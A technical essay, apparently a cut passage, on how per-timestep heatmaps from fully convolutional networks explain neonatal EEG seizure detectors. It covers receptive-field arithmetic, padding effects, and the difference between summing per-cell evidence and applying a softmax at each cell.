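# Per-timestep heatmaps from fully convolutional networks as explanations of clinical time-series classifiers

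## Classifying a medical recording and colouring it by time

A per-timestep heatmap is a band of colour laid over a medical recording, meant to show which moments led a neural network to its classification. The recording is typically an electroencephalogram (EEG), which measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, or an electrocardiogram (ECG), which measures the heart's electrical activity. Fully convolutional networks suit such maps because the values in their last convolutional layer are still in time order. A programmer can convert those values to colours and stretch them to the length of the recording, without using a separate explanation algorithm.

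A seizure detector for newborn babies, built at University College Cork, shows the method in its simplest form. *Neonatal Seizure Detection Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (O'Shea, Lightbody and colleagues, 2017) presented the first version. *Neonatal seizure detection from raw multi-channel EEG using a fully convolutional architecture* (O'Shea, Lightbody and colleagues, 2021) describes a stronger successor, which dates from 2020, when the paper appeared in the journal *Neural Networks*.

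### Seizures without outward signs

Seizures are the most common neurological emergency in newborns. *The ILAE classification of seizures and the epilepsies* (Pressler, Cilio and colleagues, 2021), a position paper for the International League Against Epilepsy, gives a rate of one to five per 1,000 live births. The most common cause is hypoxic-ischaemic encephalopathy (HIE), brain injury from a shortage of oxygen and blood.

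Neonatal seizures are hard to detect by watching the baby. In some groups, especially infants with HIE, 50 to 80% of seizures show only on the EEG. Visible movements are also easy to misread. Pressler and colleagues cite a study in which 137 health professionals watched 20 video clips of babies' sudden movements and classified each as a seizure or another event. They averaged 10 correct out of 20, no better than chance. Yet many neonatal units have little or no access to full EEG, and those that have the equipment often lack someone on site who can read it. According to O'Shea and colleagues, staff who rely on clinical signs reliably detect as few as 10% of seizures.

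An expert looking for seizures in an EEG looks for a rhythm that changes. In *ACNS Standardized EEG Terminology and Categorization*, Tsuchida, Wusthoff and colleagues define a seizure for the American Clinical Neurophysiology Society as a sudden, abnormal event with a repetitive and evolving pattern, a voltage of at least 2 microvolts from peak to peak, and a duration of at least ten seconds. "Evolving" means that the frequency, voltage, shape or location of the waves changes unmistakably, so a rhythm that continues unchanged for a minute is not a seizure. An evolving burst of seven seconds is classed as a brief rhythmic discharge. The ten-second minimum is a convention, which Pressler and colleagues call arbitrary. Their own definition requires only that the pattern last long enough to show its onset, evolution and end. The Cork network classifies eight-second windows, so no single window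 can contain a whole seizure that meets the ten-second rule.

Automatic detectors could watch the trace around the clock. But electrodes also pick up the heartbeat, breathing, movement and sweat, and some of these artefacts are as rhythmic as a seizure. A nurse or doctor called to the cot by an alarm therefore needs to know what set it off. If the alarm gives only a probability, somebody has to read the EEG from scratch, which few people on the unit can do. According to *Advanced Multimodal Learning for Seizure Detection and Prediction* (2026), a review of the field, clinicians want reasoning that ties a model's output to known signs of seizure, and even accurate models have trouble gaining credibility without it. A heatmap is a way to try to supply some of that reasoning with little extra work, by directing the eye to a few seconds of trace.

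### From samples to a class score

A time series is an ordered list of numbers. One EEG channel, sampled 32 times a second for eight seconds, gives a list of 256. To classify it, a convolutional network slides short filters along the list. At each position, a filter multiplies neighbouring samples by its weights and adds up the results, an operation called convolution. *Deep learning for time series classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2018) gives the simple example of a filter with three weights, each equal to one third, which outputs a moving average. A filter with weights −1, 0, 1 gives a large value wherever the signal is rising. Training adjusts the weights to improve the network's classifications.

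Each filter applies the same weights at every position, so a given waveform produces the same response early or late in the window, except near the edges. The filter yields one value per position, and this series of values is called a feature map. Each later layer runs its filters over the previous layer's feature maps, combining patterns from a wider stretch of the input. The feature maps of the last convolutional layer are called the final maps, and a cell is one position along time in them. Each cell depends on a range of input samples, called its receptive field, rather than on a single instant.

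At the end the network has to get from a series of values to one verdict. Global average pooling does this by replacing each feature map with its mean over time. The Cork detector has exactly two final maps, one for seizure and one for background, and their means serve directly as class scores, the raw numbers for each class. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. For scores *s*₁ and *s*₂, the probability of the first class is

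*p*₁ = exp(*s*₁) / (exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂)).

With scores of 2 for seizure and 1 for background, this gives about 0.73 for seizure and 0.27 for background.

Many older networks put a fully connected layer at this point, with a separate weight for every feature at every position. Averaging is cruder but easier to trace, because every cell of a final map has equal weight in the mean and can still be inspected. The heatmap comes from these cells.

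Colouring the cells causes no problem until someone reads the colours as an attribution, a measure of how much each part of the input contributed to the model's output. An attribution can be wrong about the model, or it can be right and still look absurd to a neurologist. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model computes, and plausibility is how well it agrees with what a human expert expects. Suppose a detector has learned to raise alarms at the rhythm of a baby's breathing. A map that colours the breathing artefact is faithful but implausible. A map that coloured a nearby run of sharp waves instead would look right to the neurologist but hide the detector's fault.

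Published work easily confuses an explanation's plausibility with evidence that the model relied on the highlighted inputs. *Interpretable Multimodal EEG-ECG Framework for Neonatal Seizure Prediction and Patient-Adaptive Transfer Learning* (2025) reports SHAP values, which divide a model's output among its inputs, for 18 EEG channels and compares the high-scoring channels with the places where clinicians had reported seizures. The two partly overlapped for most babies. The study interprets this as a sign that the model had captured physiologically meaningful patterns, and attributes the mismatches to the early spread of abnormal activity or to differences between babies. Since it doesn't count the mismatches against the model, it is hard to see what result would have done so. The overlap is evidence that the explanation is plausible, but testing whether the model depended on those channels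 would require a different experiment, such as altering them and recording the change in the output.

### From images to EEG

The architecture began in image segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel of an image. Jonathan Long, Evan Shelhamer and Trevor Darrell published their fully convolutional network for this task in 2015. It output a map of classes and was trained on images with a label for each pixel. A year later, Zhou and colleagues introduced the class activation map (CAM) for networks that give one label to a whole image. The CAM is a by-product of classification that shows which regions contributed to the label.

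Wang, Yan and Oates (2016), in *Time Series Classification from Scratch with Deep Neural Networks*, carried both ideas over to time series. Their network stacks three convolutional layers of 128, 256 and 128 filters, averages each of the last 128 feature maps over time, and passes the averages to a softmax classifier. On 44 benchmark datasets it had the lowest error, outright or tied, on 18, more than any of the ten other methods in the comparison, although on error per class its lead over the next four was not statistically significant. The CAM for a class *c* at time *t* is

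*M*ᶜ(*t*) = Σₖ *w*ₖᶜ *S*ₖ(*t*),

where *S*ₖ(*t*) is the value of feature map *k* at that time and *w*ₖᶜ is the weight the classifier gives to feature map *k* for class *c*. Averaged over time, the map gives back the class score, apart from any constant the classifier adds. So there is a real sense in which it breaks the score down by moment.

Wang and colleagues went further and wrote that the map "directly indicates the importance" of the activation at each moment. They supported this with coloured curves from two of the datasets. In one dataset, the map for the first class highlights a sharp drop in the curve, and the map for another class highlights a long plateau. These highlights make sense to a reader, which is again evidence of plausibility.

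In segmentation, each position has its own label, so training corrects the output at each position. A time-series classifier has one label for the whole series, and training compares that label with a prediction made from averages over time. The values at individual timesteps often look informative and may be, but training doesn't check each one against a label as it does in segmentation.

### The Cork detector and its data

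The Cork recordings come from 18 full-term babies in the intensive care unit of Cork University Maternity Hospital, all of whom had seizures from HIE. The eight-channel recordings total 834 hours and contain 1,389 seizures. Two specialists in neonatal EEG independently marked the seizures with the help of synchronised video of the cot, then discussed disagreements until they reached consensus. The team did not remove artefacts or select clean stretches, so the data resemble what a monitor in the unit would pick up.

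Every seizure in the set has a weak label, in which specialists marked when the seizure started and ended but not which channels carried it. A strong label also names the channel. A neonatal seizure can stay in a single channel or migrate from one to another, so if an engineer copies a weak label to all eight channels, seven of them may be labelled as seizure while showing ordinary background. Strong labels take specialists much longer to produce. Only 617 of the 4,503 minutes of seizure in the Cork data have them, about one minute in seven.

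Before the neural networks, the best detector on these recordings was a support vector machine, a conventional classifier that used 55 features engineers had designed for the task, including power in narrow frequency bands, the number of peaks and several kinds of entropy. The 2017 network used the raw signal instead, filtered and downsampled to 32 samples a second. O'Shea and colleagues trained it on 17 babies, tested it on the eighteenth, and repeated this until each baby had been the test case. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen seizure window gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without seizure, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. The network averaged 97.1% and the support vector machine 96.5%. O'Shea and colleagues called the results "comparable", which is about right, since the network did better on ten babies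 and worse on six, and most of the average gain came from one baby, whose AUC rose from 88.6% to 97.2%.

*Investigating the Impact of CNN Depth on Neonatal Seizure Detection Performance*, a 2018 follow-up, reports that a network with 11 convolutional layers outperformed the feature-based system. The 2020 detector takes in all channels together, computes a seizure value for each, and keeps the maximum. It can therefore be trained on weak labels, which mark a seizure without identifying the channels it appears in. This made more than 40 times as many EEG samples available for training. The mean AUC reached 98.5%, against 96.6% for the support vector machine. A version restricted to single channels and strong labels scored 98.1%, so most of the improvement over the older system came with the convolutional design and a smaller part with the extra data.

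In a single test on 79 babies recorded in Helsinki, whose data was not used in training, the AUC was 95.6%. A feature-based system developed on the Helsinki recordings had scored 95.5% on them. These figures are now dated; in *Scaling convolutional neural networks achieves expert level seizure detection in neonatal EEG*, Hogan, Mathieson and colleagues (2025) trained and tested their network on over 50,000 hours of annotated EEG.

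None of these scores evaluates the heatmap. The AUC measures whether the detector ranks windows correctly, and a detector can do that for reasons its map doesn't show. O'Shea and colleagues gave only a handful of examples to support the map itself. In 2017 they took a minute of seizure that the network had classified with a probability of 0.97, found where the seizure map was high, and highlighted the matching ten seconds of EEG. They also printed three clips that the network rated as highly representative of seizure. Clinical experts had judged all four examples to be seizures. The 2020 paper shows a 25-second coloured trace of three channels from one seizure, with a softmax applied to the two final maps at each cell.

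The wording shifted between the two papers. In 2017 the values indicated how far a waveform "resembles seizure or non-seizure". In 2020 high values mark patterns that ["contributed highly to a seizure decision"](#)

An expert can judge by eye whether a stretch of EEG resembles a seizure, because resemblance is a property of the waveform. But looking at the EEG cannot show whether that stretch contributed to the network's output, which depends on how the network calculates the probability of seizure from the recording's samples through the final maps.

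## Tracing each output position back to the recording

The layer sizes determine which stretch of the recording each cell depends on, so the stretch is the same for every baby and every set of trained weights. Each cell covers about a second and a half of EEG in the 2017 detector and several seconds in its more accurate successors, which makes their maps less precise in time.

### Why convolution keeps time order

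A convolutional layer calculates each output value from a few neighbouring inputs. O'Shea and colleagues write the value of feature map *k* at position *i* as

*h*ᵢᵏ = max(0, (*W*ᵏ ∗ *x*)ᵢ + *b*ₖ),

where *x* is the output of the layer before, *W*ᵏ holds the filter's weights, *b*ₖ is a constant and the asterisk stands for convolution. Taking the maximum with zero, an operation called a rectified linear unit (ReLU), turns negative results into zero. If the filter is four samples wide, output 0 comes from inputs 0 to 3, output 1 from inputs 1 to 4, and so on along the signal. Later outputs always come from later inputs, so the order of time survives.

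Pooling preserves the link between output positions and the recording for the same reason. An average pooling layer takes the mean of a short run of neighbouring values, moves along by a fixed number of positions, called the stride, and repeats. A stride of 2 roughly halves the length of the series without rearranging it. The Cork team also tried taking the maximum of each run, which gave slightly worse results. They attributed this to the maximum showing only whether a waveform is present, while the mean also reflects how much of it there is.

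The outputs of a dense layer, also called a fully connected layer, have no time order. *Neonatal seizure detection*, O'Shea's (2020) doctoral thesis on these detectors, describes an early EEG network with such a layer. The network's last pooling layer produced 16 feature maps of 31 values each. The network joined these into a list of 496 numbers and passed it to a dense layer of eight nodes, each of which took its own weighted sum of all 496. Every node therefore depends on the entire window, so node 3 does not come before node 4 in time. Swapping the two nodes, together with their weights, would not change the network's answers.

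A heatmap of the 31 positions before the dense layer would not show how each one affected the classification, even though the positions were still in order. Each position's effect passes through eight nodes that also depend on every other position, so the same value can raise the score in one recording and lower it in another. The dense layer also needs a separate weight for each position, so the network can only take inputs of one length. The fully convolutional version accepts recordings of any length.

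Global average pooling also discards the order, because a mean doesn't depend on the order of its terms. In the Cork design, the network pools only after it has calculated the final maps.

### The 2017 network, layer by layer

The input is a 256-sample window from one EEG channel. It passes through six convolutional layers, all with filters four samples wide. The first five layers have 32 filters each, and the sixth has two, which produce the final maps. Between the convolutional layers are two average pooling layers, with widths of 8 and 4 and a stride of 2. The convolutions have 16,930 weights and biases in total. A normalisation step after the third convolution rescales each position separately, so it doesn't affect the tracing.

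Three numbers describe the series after each layer: its length, the receptive field *r* of one position, and the step *j*, which is the distance in input samples between neighbouring positions. For a layer with filter or pool width *f* and stride *s*, the rules are

new length = ⌊(old length − *f*) / *s*⌋ + 1,
new *r* = old *r* + (*f* − 1) × old *j*,
new *j* = old *j* × *s*,

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. Before the first layer, *r* and *j* are both 1.

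| Layer | Width | Stride | Length | Receptive field | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | – | – | 256 | 1 | 1 |
| Convolution 1 | 4 | 1 | 253 | 4 | 1 |
| Convolution 2 | 4 | 1 | 250 | 7 | 1 |
| Convolution 3 | 4 | 1 | 247 | 10 | 1 |
| Average pool | 8 | 2 | 120 | 17 | 2 |
| Convolution 4 | 4 | 1 | 117 | 23 | 2 |
| Convolution 5 | 4 | 1 | 114 | 29 | 2 |
| Average pool | 4 | 2 | 56 | 35 | 4 |
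| Convolution 6 | 4 | 1 | 53 | 47 | 4 |

Each of the first three convolutions widens the receptive field by three samples. The pool of width 8 adds seven and doubles the step between adjacent positions, so each of the next two convolutions adds six. After the second pool the step is four samples, and the last convolution adds twelve, although its filter is no wider than the first one's. Short filters can cover a long stretch of the recording because each stride multiplies the widening from every later layer.

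The team first tried filters of one to four seconds on the raw signal, and these nearly matched the older feature-based system. It switched to short filters later. A filter of four samples spans an eighth of a second, far too short for a slow wave, but stacking such filters let the network pick up fast changes in its early layers and slow ones in its late layers.

Samples are numbered from 0 to 255 and cells from 0 to 52. Because the network does not pad the signal, cell 0 starts at sample 0, and each later cell starts four samples after the previous one. Cell *i* therefore covers samples 4*i* to 4*i* + 46, centred on sample 4*i* + 23. Cell 26, the middle cell, covers samples 104 to 150, or roughly 3.3 to 4.7 seconds into the window.

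O'Shea and colleagues state the same width, 47 samples or approximately 1.5 seconds. The 2020 paper prints a formula for calculating it,

RF_M = (RF_{M−1} − 1) × *s* + *f*,

with layer *M* − 1 coming before layer *M*. Anyone who uses this needs to run it from the last layer back to the input, which gives 4, 10, 13, 16, 38, 41, 44 and finally 47. In the printed direction it gives 69 for the same network.

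### What a coloured cell covers

Neighbouring cells share 43 of their 47 samples, so a map can be expected to change smoothly. Two cells must be at least twelve places apart to share no samples, so at most five of the 53 cells (0, 12, 24, 36 and 48, for example) can be chosen without overlap. A run of ten warm-coloured cells could therefore come from one sharp wave rather than from ten separate pieces of evidence.

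*What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) defines an input's *projective field* as the set of units it reaches. In the middle of the window, a single sample reaches 11 or 12 cells. The centres of twelve neighbouring cells span 44 samples, so a disturbance lasting one thirty-second of a second can colour a band almost a second and a half wide. The team's earlier filtering of the EEG adds slightly to this blurring, because each filtered sample already mixes neighbouring raw ones.

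To overlay the map on the trace, software must stretch 53 values across 256 samples. It may repeat each value or draw a smooth curve between them, but neither adds resolution. A smooth curve can also mislead, since its peak may fall between two cells, at a moment for which the network calculated no value.

Simple stretching also puts the colours in the wrong place. If software divides the eight seconds into 53 equal bands, the band for cell 0 sits at the very start of the window, although the cell's centre is 0.7 seconds in. The error falls to zero in the middle and rises to about 0.7 seconds again at the other end. Highlights therefore appear too close to the ends of the window, by up to half the width of a receptive field. Placing each cell at its own centre, (4*i* + 23)/32 seconds, and leaving the first and last 0.7 seconds uncoloured corrects this.

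Because of the four-sample step, shifting the whole signal by four samples shifts the final maps by exactly one cell, except at the ends. Shifting it by one, two or three samples changes the values in the maps, because the pooling layers then average different runs of values. The maps therefore follow the signal exactly only when the shift is a multiple of an eighth of a second, although convolutional networks are often described as insensitive to position.

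The cells in the detector's overlapping windows line up. Each window starts one second after the previous one, which is 32 samples or eight cells, so cell 8 of one window and cell 0 of the next cover the same EEG and have the same value. An engineer could therefore run the network once over a longer stretch instead of on each window separately. A minute of EEG would give 469 cells.

### Edges and padding

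The ends of a window affect the class score less than the middle does. The first sample reaches only cell 0, and the last reaches none, because the first pool moves two positions at a time and stops one short of the end, leaving out the only position that depends on sample 255. Each cell makes up 1/53 of the mean that becomes the class score, and a sample in the middle can affect twelve cells, while a sample at the start can affect only one. A sharp wave in the first tenth of a second would barely affect the score. With overlapping windows this does little harm, because the same wave will be in the middle of the window a few seconds later. It matters more for someone who studies a single window and takes a pale edge to mean that nothing happened there.

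Many networks avoid the shrinkage by padding, which adds artificial samples, usually zeros, at both ends before each convolution so that the output is as long as the input. With padding, the 2017 network would have 64 cells instead of 53, and about six at each end would depend partly on the added samples. If the signal is well above zero at the boundary, the padding creates a sudden drop, and a filter that responds to falling signals will respond to it.

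Early, Cheung and colleagues (2023) found in *Inherently Interpretable Time Series Classification via Multiple Instance Learning* that zero padding biased three standard time-series networks, including the fully convolutional one of Wang and colleagues, towards the start and end of the series. They switched to replicate padding, which repeats the first or last real value, and report that this reduced the bias.

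The evidence that replicate padding improved explanations comes from a small experiment in which Early and colleagues added the parts of their system one by one. They measured AOPCR, which compares the drop in class score from removing the highest-ranked time steps with the drop from removing random ones. Replicate padding raised the average AOPCR over three datasets from 0.84 to 2.06, but nearly all of that gain came from one dataset, where AOPCR rose from 0.63 to 4.02. The other two gained 0.05 and 0.23. Early and colleagues had picked these datasets because their full system improved accuracy most on them. They also added the padding only after two other changes, and they caution that the experiment cannot separate its effect from the order of the steps. The bias is mechanically plausible, but how much it distorts a typical map is much less certain.

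Replicate padding has a drawback for EEG because it adds a flat line, which a living brain doesn't produce. Continuous monitoring rarely needs padding, since real EEG lies on both sides of almost every window. The 2017 design uses this neighboring signal by overlapping its windows instead of padding them.

### Uneven influence within the range

The receptive field sets an outer limit on what can affect a cell. Within it, some samples usually have far more influence than others. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured the influence of an input on an output by the partial derivative, that is, how much the output changes when the input changes by a tiny amount. They called the region where this influence is more than negligible the effective receptive field. (The 2017 guide that defines the projective field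 uses the same phrase for the whole range of possible influence, so the term needs checking wherever it appears.)

Influence is uneven because an input near the centre can reach the output by many routes through the layers, and an input at the edge by very few. For a stack of *n* convolutional layers of width *k*, with equal weights and no ReLUs, Luo and colleagues showed that influence follows an approximately bell-shaped curve with a standard deviation of

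√(*n*(*k*² − 1)/12).

The bell-shaped spread of influence widens with the square root of the number of layers, while the full receptive field grows in proportion to depth. Doubling the depth therefore doubles the receptive field but widens the bell by only about 40%. The same shape appeared with random filter weights, and approximately the same shape with the ReLUs restored.

They then looked at trained networks, including one that labels street scenes. Its receptive field was 505 pixels across, but its effective field was about 100 pixels in diameter before training and almost 150 afterwards, still less than a third of the possible width. These networks have connections that skip layers, which make the effective field smaller. The Cork detectors have no such connections, so the proportion does not carry over to EEG.

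The route-counting argument carries over, and the routes in the 2017 detector can be counted exactly. If we follow one feature map per layer, 131,072 routes lead from the input to a given cell. The sample at the centre of the receptive field has 7,424 of them, and the sample at either end has one. The middle 27 samples, which span 0.84 seconds of EEG, account for 96% of the routes. If every filter had equal weights, a cell would therefore mostly reflect roughly the middle half of its 1.5-second receptive field.

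Real filters have unequal weights, and a ReLU that outputs zero blocks every path through it for that recording, so the effective field of a trained detector varies from one stretch of EEG to the next. Measuring it for a particular cell takes little computation. The gradient is set to 1 at that cell and 0 at all others, and backpropagation, the procedure that calculates gradients during training, is run down to the input. Neither the 2017 nor the 2020 detector paper reports doing this. Without this measurement, marking a cell at its centre is a sensible guess, and only the full 47 samples are certain to contain what affected it.

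### Wider receptive fields, better detection

The next Cork network, by contrast, has final maps of only two cells, each covering 212 of the 256 input samples, or 6.6 seconds. *Investigating the Impact of CNN Depth on Neonatal Seizure Detection Performance* describes its 11 convolutional layers, with filters three samples wide, and its three average pools with a stride of 3. The team kept adding layers until another convolution would no longer fit. Cell 0 covers samples 0 to 211 and cell 1 covers samples 27 to 238, so they share 87% of their input, and neither covers the last half-second of the window.

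It detected seizures better, raising the mean AUC from 97.03% for the six-layer network to 97.61%, with an improvement in 15 of the 18 babies. AUC90 rose more, from 83.22% to 86.85%. This measure counts only the thresholds at which the detector correctly passes over more than 90% of seizure-free windows, so it is more relevant to a ward that can tolerate few false alarms. In one baby, however, AUC fell from 91.93% to 87.25%. This comparison can't isolate the cause of the improvement, because the two networks differ in depth, filter width, stride and number of weights as well as in receptive field.

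O'Shea and colleagues tried to separate these in their 2020 paper. They built their single-channel detector from identical blocks followed by a final convolution with two filters. Each block had three convolutional layers of width 3 and a pooling layer. They varied the number of blocks from one to five, which gave 4 to 16 convolutional layers, and set the pooling stride to one, two or three. The receptive field could reach 256 samples, the whole window. They ran the full leave-one-baby-out test three times for each design, from different random starting points.

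Changing the stride changes the receptive field but not the number of weights, so designs with the same number of blocks can be compared directly. Most of the improvement in AUC came with wider receptive fields, while extra depth and extra weights did not reliably help. The design with five blocks and a stride of one had as many weights as any in the experiment but still did poorly compared with the other depths. Results on the validation data, which the team used to choose a design, followed the same pattern as those on the held-out babies.

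Another experiment in O'Shea's thesis supports this. It varied the number of feature maps per layer but kept the number of blocks and the stride fixed, which also fixed the receptive field. Going from 16 to 32 maps increased the number of weights from 6,500 to 25,500 and raised the test AUC by 0.12 percentage points. Going to 64 maps and 100,000 weights added another 0.09 points, and at 128 maps the AUC fell slightly.

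I don't think the stride comparison isolates the effect of width, because a larger stride also leaves the later layers with fewer, more widely spaced positions.

Even so, width is a plausible cause. Most neonatal seizures have rhythms below about 7.5 waves a second, and many are much slower. At one wave a second, a 47-sample cell holds only a wave and a half, too little to show that a pattern repeats.

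### What the extra width costs the map

A wide receptive field lets each cell use more of the recording, which helps the detector but makes the map less precise. In a 256-sample window, a high value in a cell that covers 47 samples narrows the search to 18% of the window. A high value in a cell that covers 212 samples narrows it only to 83%, which tells the reader almost nothing except that the window scored highly. If a cell covers all 256 samples, its colour shows only the score for the whole window. Sliding such a detector along the recording gives a coloured band, but the band is a plot of the detector's output over time, which any classifier can produce, with or without a dense layer.

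This is slightly less of a problem because samples near the middle of a cell's span tend to influence it more than those at the edges. In the 2018 network, if all weights were equal, roughly 95% of the routes from the input to a cell would start in the middle 4.3 seconds of its 6.6-second span. That is still more than half the window, and the centres of the two cells are less than a second apart.

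Dilated convolution, which O'Shea and colleagues mention as a success in image segmentation, spaces out the samples that a filter multiplies. This enlarges the receptive field without reducing the number of output positions. A detector built this way could have a heatmap cell for every sample. Its map would look much sharper than the two-cell map, but each cell would still depend on several seconds of EEG.

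The receptive field of the network behind the published 2020 heatmap appears only as a label on a plot of the results. O'Shea identifies the chosen design as three blocks with a pool stride of three, which is enough to set limits on the field. The convolutions and strides make it at least 133 samples wide, before counting the width of the pools, and the window caps it at 256. Each cell therefore covers between 4.2 and 8 seconds of EEG, and neighbouring cells are 27 samples, or 0.84 seconds, apart. If the network were run once over a 25-second trace like the one in the paper, it would give at most about 30 values per channel.

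## Turning two feature maps into a decision and a heatmap

The detector and the heatmap both apply a softmax to the two final feature maps. The detector first averages each map over time and then applies the softmax once, while the heatmap applies the softmax at each time position without averaging. The heatmap can therefore look warm along three quarters of a window that the detector classifies as background.

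### The decision as a sum over cells

Let *s*ᵢ be the value of the seizure map at cell *i*, *b*ᵢ the value of the background map there, and *n* the number of cells in the window, which is 53 in the 2017 detector. Global average pooling gives the two class scores,

*S* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *s*ᵢ and *B* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *b*ᵢ,

and the softmax turns them into the probability of seizure,

*P* = exp(*S*) / (exp(*S*) + exp(*B*)).

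Dividing the top and bottom of this fraction by exp(*S*) leaves

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*S* − *B*))) = σ(*S* − *B*),

where σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into one between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5. Only the difference between the scores matters. Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.73, and so do scores of 102 and 101.

The difference between two averages is the average of the differences, so

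*P* = σ((1/*n*) Σᵢ *d*ᵢ), with *d*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ.

The number *d*ᵢ, the cell's evidence difference, is positive where the cell favours seizure and negative where it favours background. The score difference *S* − *B* is exactly the mean of the *n* evidence differences, so each cell contributes *d*ᵢ/*n*. The score difference is also the log-odds of seizure, ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)). A probability of 0.97 corresponds to log-odds of about 3.5, so the evidence differences in a 53-cell window with that probability add up to about 184.

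Setting one cell's evidence difference to zero changes the score difference by *d*ᵢ/*n*, whatever the other cells contain, which is a stronger property than most heatmaps have. Contributions add up in the score difference but not in the probability. The effect on the probability depends on the other cells, because the sigmoid is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. A contribution of 0.5 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.62, but from 0.97 only to 0.98.

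Dividing by *n* weakens the effect of a few decisive moments in a long series. Suppose one cell in a 53-cell window has an evidence difference of 6 and the rest are neutral. Alone, that cell would give a probability of 0.998. In the window, it adds 0.11 to the score difference, and the probability is 0.53. *Sea-Net* (2026), which describes a compact time-series classifier, lists this dilution by a fixed mean among the limitations of the pooling layer that Early and colleagues designed. The dilution may be partly an advantage for seizure detection, since a single sharp wave is not a seizure and a detector should need more than one.

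The exact sum over cells does not extend to individual EEG samples, for two reasons. Neighbouring cells overlap, so a sample's contribution would have to combine shares from up to twelve cells. The ReLUs in the earlier layers also make the effect of one sample depend on others. For example, a unit that computes max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) outputs 1 when both samples are 1. Setting either sample to zero removes the whole output, so the two separate effects add up to 2, twice the actual output. The detector's arithmetic doesn't determine how to divide the credit in cases like this, so methods such as SHAP choose a rule.

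### When the final maps are class activation maps

The class activation map has the same additive property, as Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) showed for images in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. Averaging the feature maps and weighting them are both linear operations, so either can come first without changing the class score. (Zhou and colleagues wrote a sum where most later work has a mean, which only changes the scale.)

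Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2018) applied this in *Adversarial Complementary Learning for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*. If the last layer is a convolution of width 1 with one filter per class, and the averaging comes after it, its outputs are already the class activation maps (CAMs) and need no separate calculation. When they trained networks of both kinds, the maps highlighted the same regions apart from marginal differences, which they attributed to randomness in training. *Few Labels are all you need* (2025), which locates household appliances in electricity-meter readings, still defines the CAM in the older form, with the averaging first and the class weights second.

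Like the version of Zhang and colleagues, the Cork detector produces one final map per class and then averages each map. If its last layer were linear and one position wide, *s*ᵢ would be the CAM for seizure, *b*ᵢ the CAM for background, and *d*ᵢ the difference between them, apart from constants. But the last layer of the 2017 detector has filters four positions wide, followed by a ReLU.

Because of the ReLU, evidence against a seizure can come only through the background map. Suppose the seizure filter produces 4 at one cell and −4 at another. In a linear layer these cancel, and the mean is 0. After a ReLU they become 4 and 0, and the mean is 2, so the second cell no longer offsets the first. A linear network's CAM for seizure can be negative where the recording looks like background, but the Cork seizure map has no negative values, so anyone who views it alone sees only the evidence for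 a seizure.

The sum over *d*ᵢ still holds because the ReLU acts before the average. But it no longer extends one layer further back, to the 32 feature maps that feed the last convolution.

Without the ReLU, a filter of width 4 would give nearly the same class score as a filter of width 1 carrying the sum of the four weights. As the wider filter slides along the 56 positions of the layer below, all four weights are applied to every position except the three at each end, so the average depends on the sum of the weights and hardly at all on their order. With the ReLU, the order matters, because values that match the filter's pattern can give a different average from the same values in another order.

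This also shows that, although the contributions add up exactly, the detector's output determines their position in time only to within the width of a receptive field. With or without the ReLU, a filter whose only nonzero weight is its first and a filter with the same weight in last place produce the same series of values, displaced by three cells. Their class scores are the same except for edge effects, so the two detectors can agree on practically every recording even though their heatmaps are 12 samples, or three eighths of a second, apart.

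### Why both maps are necessary

A CAM normally explains one class. This can mislead in a two-class detector, because a cell with a seizure value of 9 and a background value of 10 appears strong in the seizure map but counts against seizure. A small increase in the seizure value *s*ᵢ raises *P* in proportion to *P*(1 − *P*)/*n*, and the same increase in the background value *b*ᵢ lowers *P* equally, so an explanation of the probability has to include both.

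Work on image classifiers supports this, although it does not settle whether an explanation should start from the class score or the softmax probabilities. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) re-implemented a method that starts from the probabilities. It concluded that this ties the explanation more closely to the actual prediction and shows why the model chose one class over the others. Tests that removed or blurred the highlighted regions supported this conclusion. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), which tests explanations on models with planted triggers, found a trade-off. CAM-type methods needed the probabilities to pick up what distinguishes a class, while explanations of the class score preserved the original activations for that class and located them better. The gap between the two shrank as the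 number of classes grew. A seizure detector has only two classes, so the choice probably matters a good deal there.

The evidence difference *d*ᵢ avoids the dilemma because it includes both classes, as an explanation of the probability should, and stays on the unbounded scale of the scores.

### A softmax at every cell

For their 2020 heatmap, O'Shea and colleagues took the step that *d*ᵢ makes unnecessary and applied a softmax to the two values at each cell:

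*h*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / (exp(*s*ᵢ) + exp(*b*ᵢ)) = σ(*d*ᵢ).

In a network without padding, *h*ᵢ is exactly the probability that the network would give if it received only the segment of input under cell *i*. Neither detector paper mentions this. In the 2017 detector, that segment is 47 samples, or 1.5 seconds of EEG. An input of that length produces a single cell, and the average of a single cell is the cell itself.

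The network trained on eight-second windows and never on clips this short, so nobody has checked whether its decisions on them are any good. These decisions also differ from contributions, because a cell's contribution grows in proportion to *d*ᵢ, while *h*ᵢ flattens out as *d*ᵢ moves away from zero.

Four invented windows show how far apart the two can get. Each has four cells, which keeps the arithmetic short.

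| Window | (*s*, *b*) at each cell | *d* at each cell | *P* | Softmax heatmap | Heatmap mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 0), (0, 1), (0, 1), (0, 1) | 6, −1, −1, −1 | 0.68 | 1.00, 0.27, 0.27, 0.27 | 0.45 |
| B | (0.75, 0) four times | 0.75 four times | 0.68 | 0.68 four times | 0.68 |
| C | (20, 0), (0, 6), (0, 6), (0, 5) | 20, −6, −6, −5 | 0.68 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.01 | 0.25 |
| D | (1, 0) three times, (0, 6) | 1, 1, 1, −6 | 0.32 | 0.73, 0.73, 0.73, 0.00 | 0.55 |

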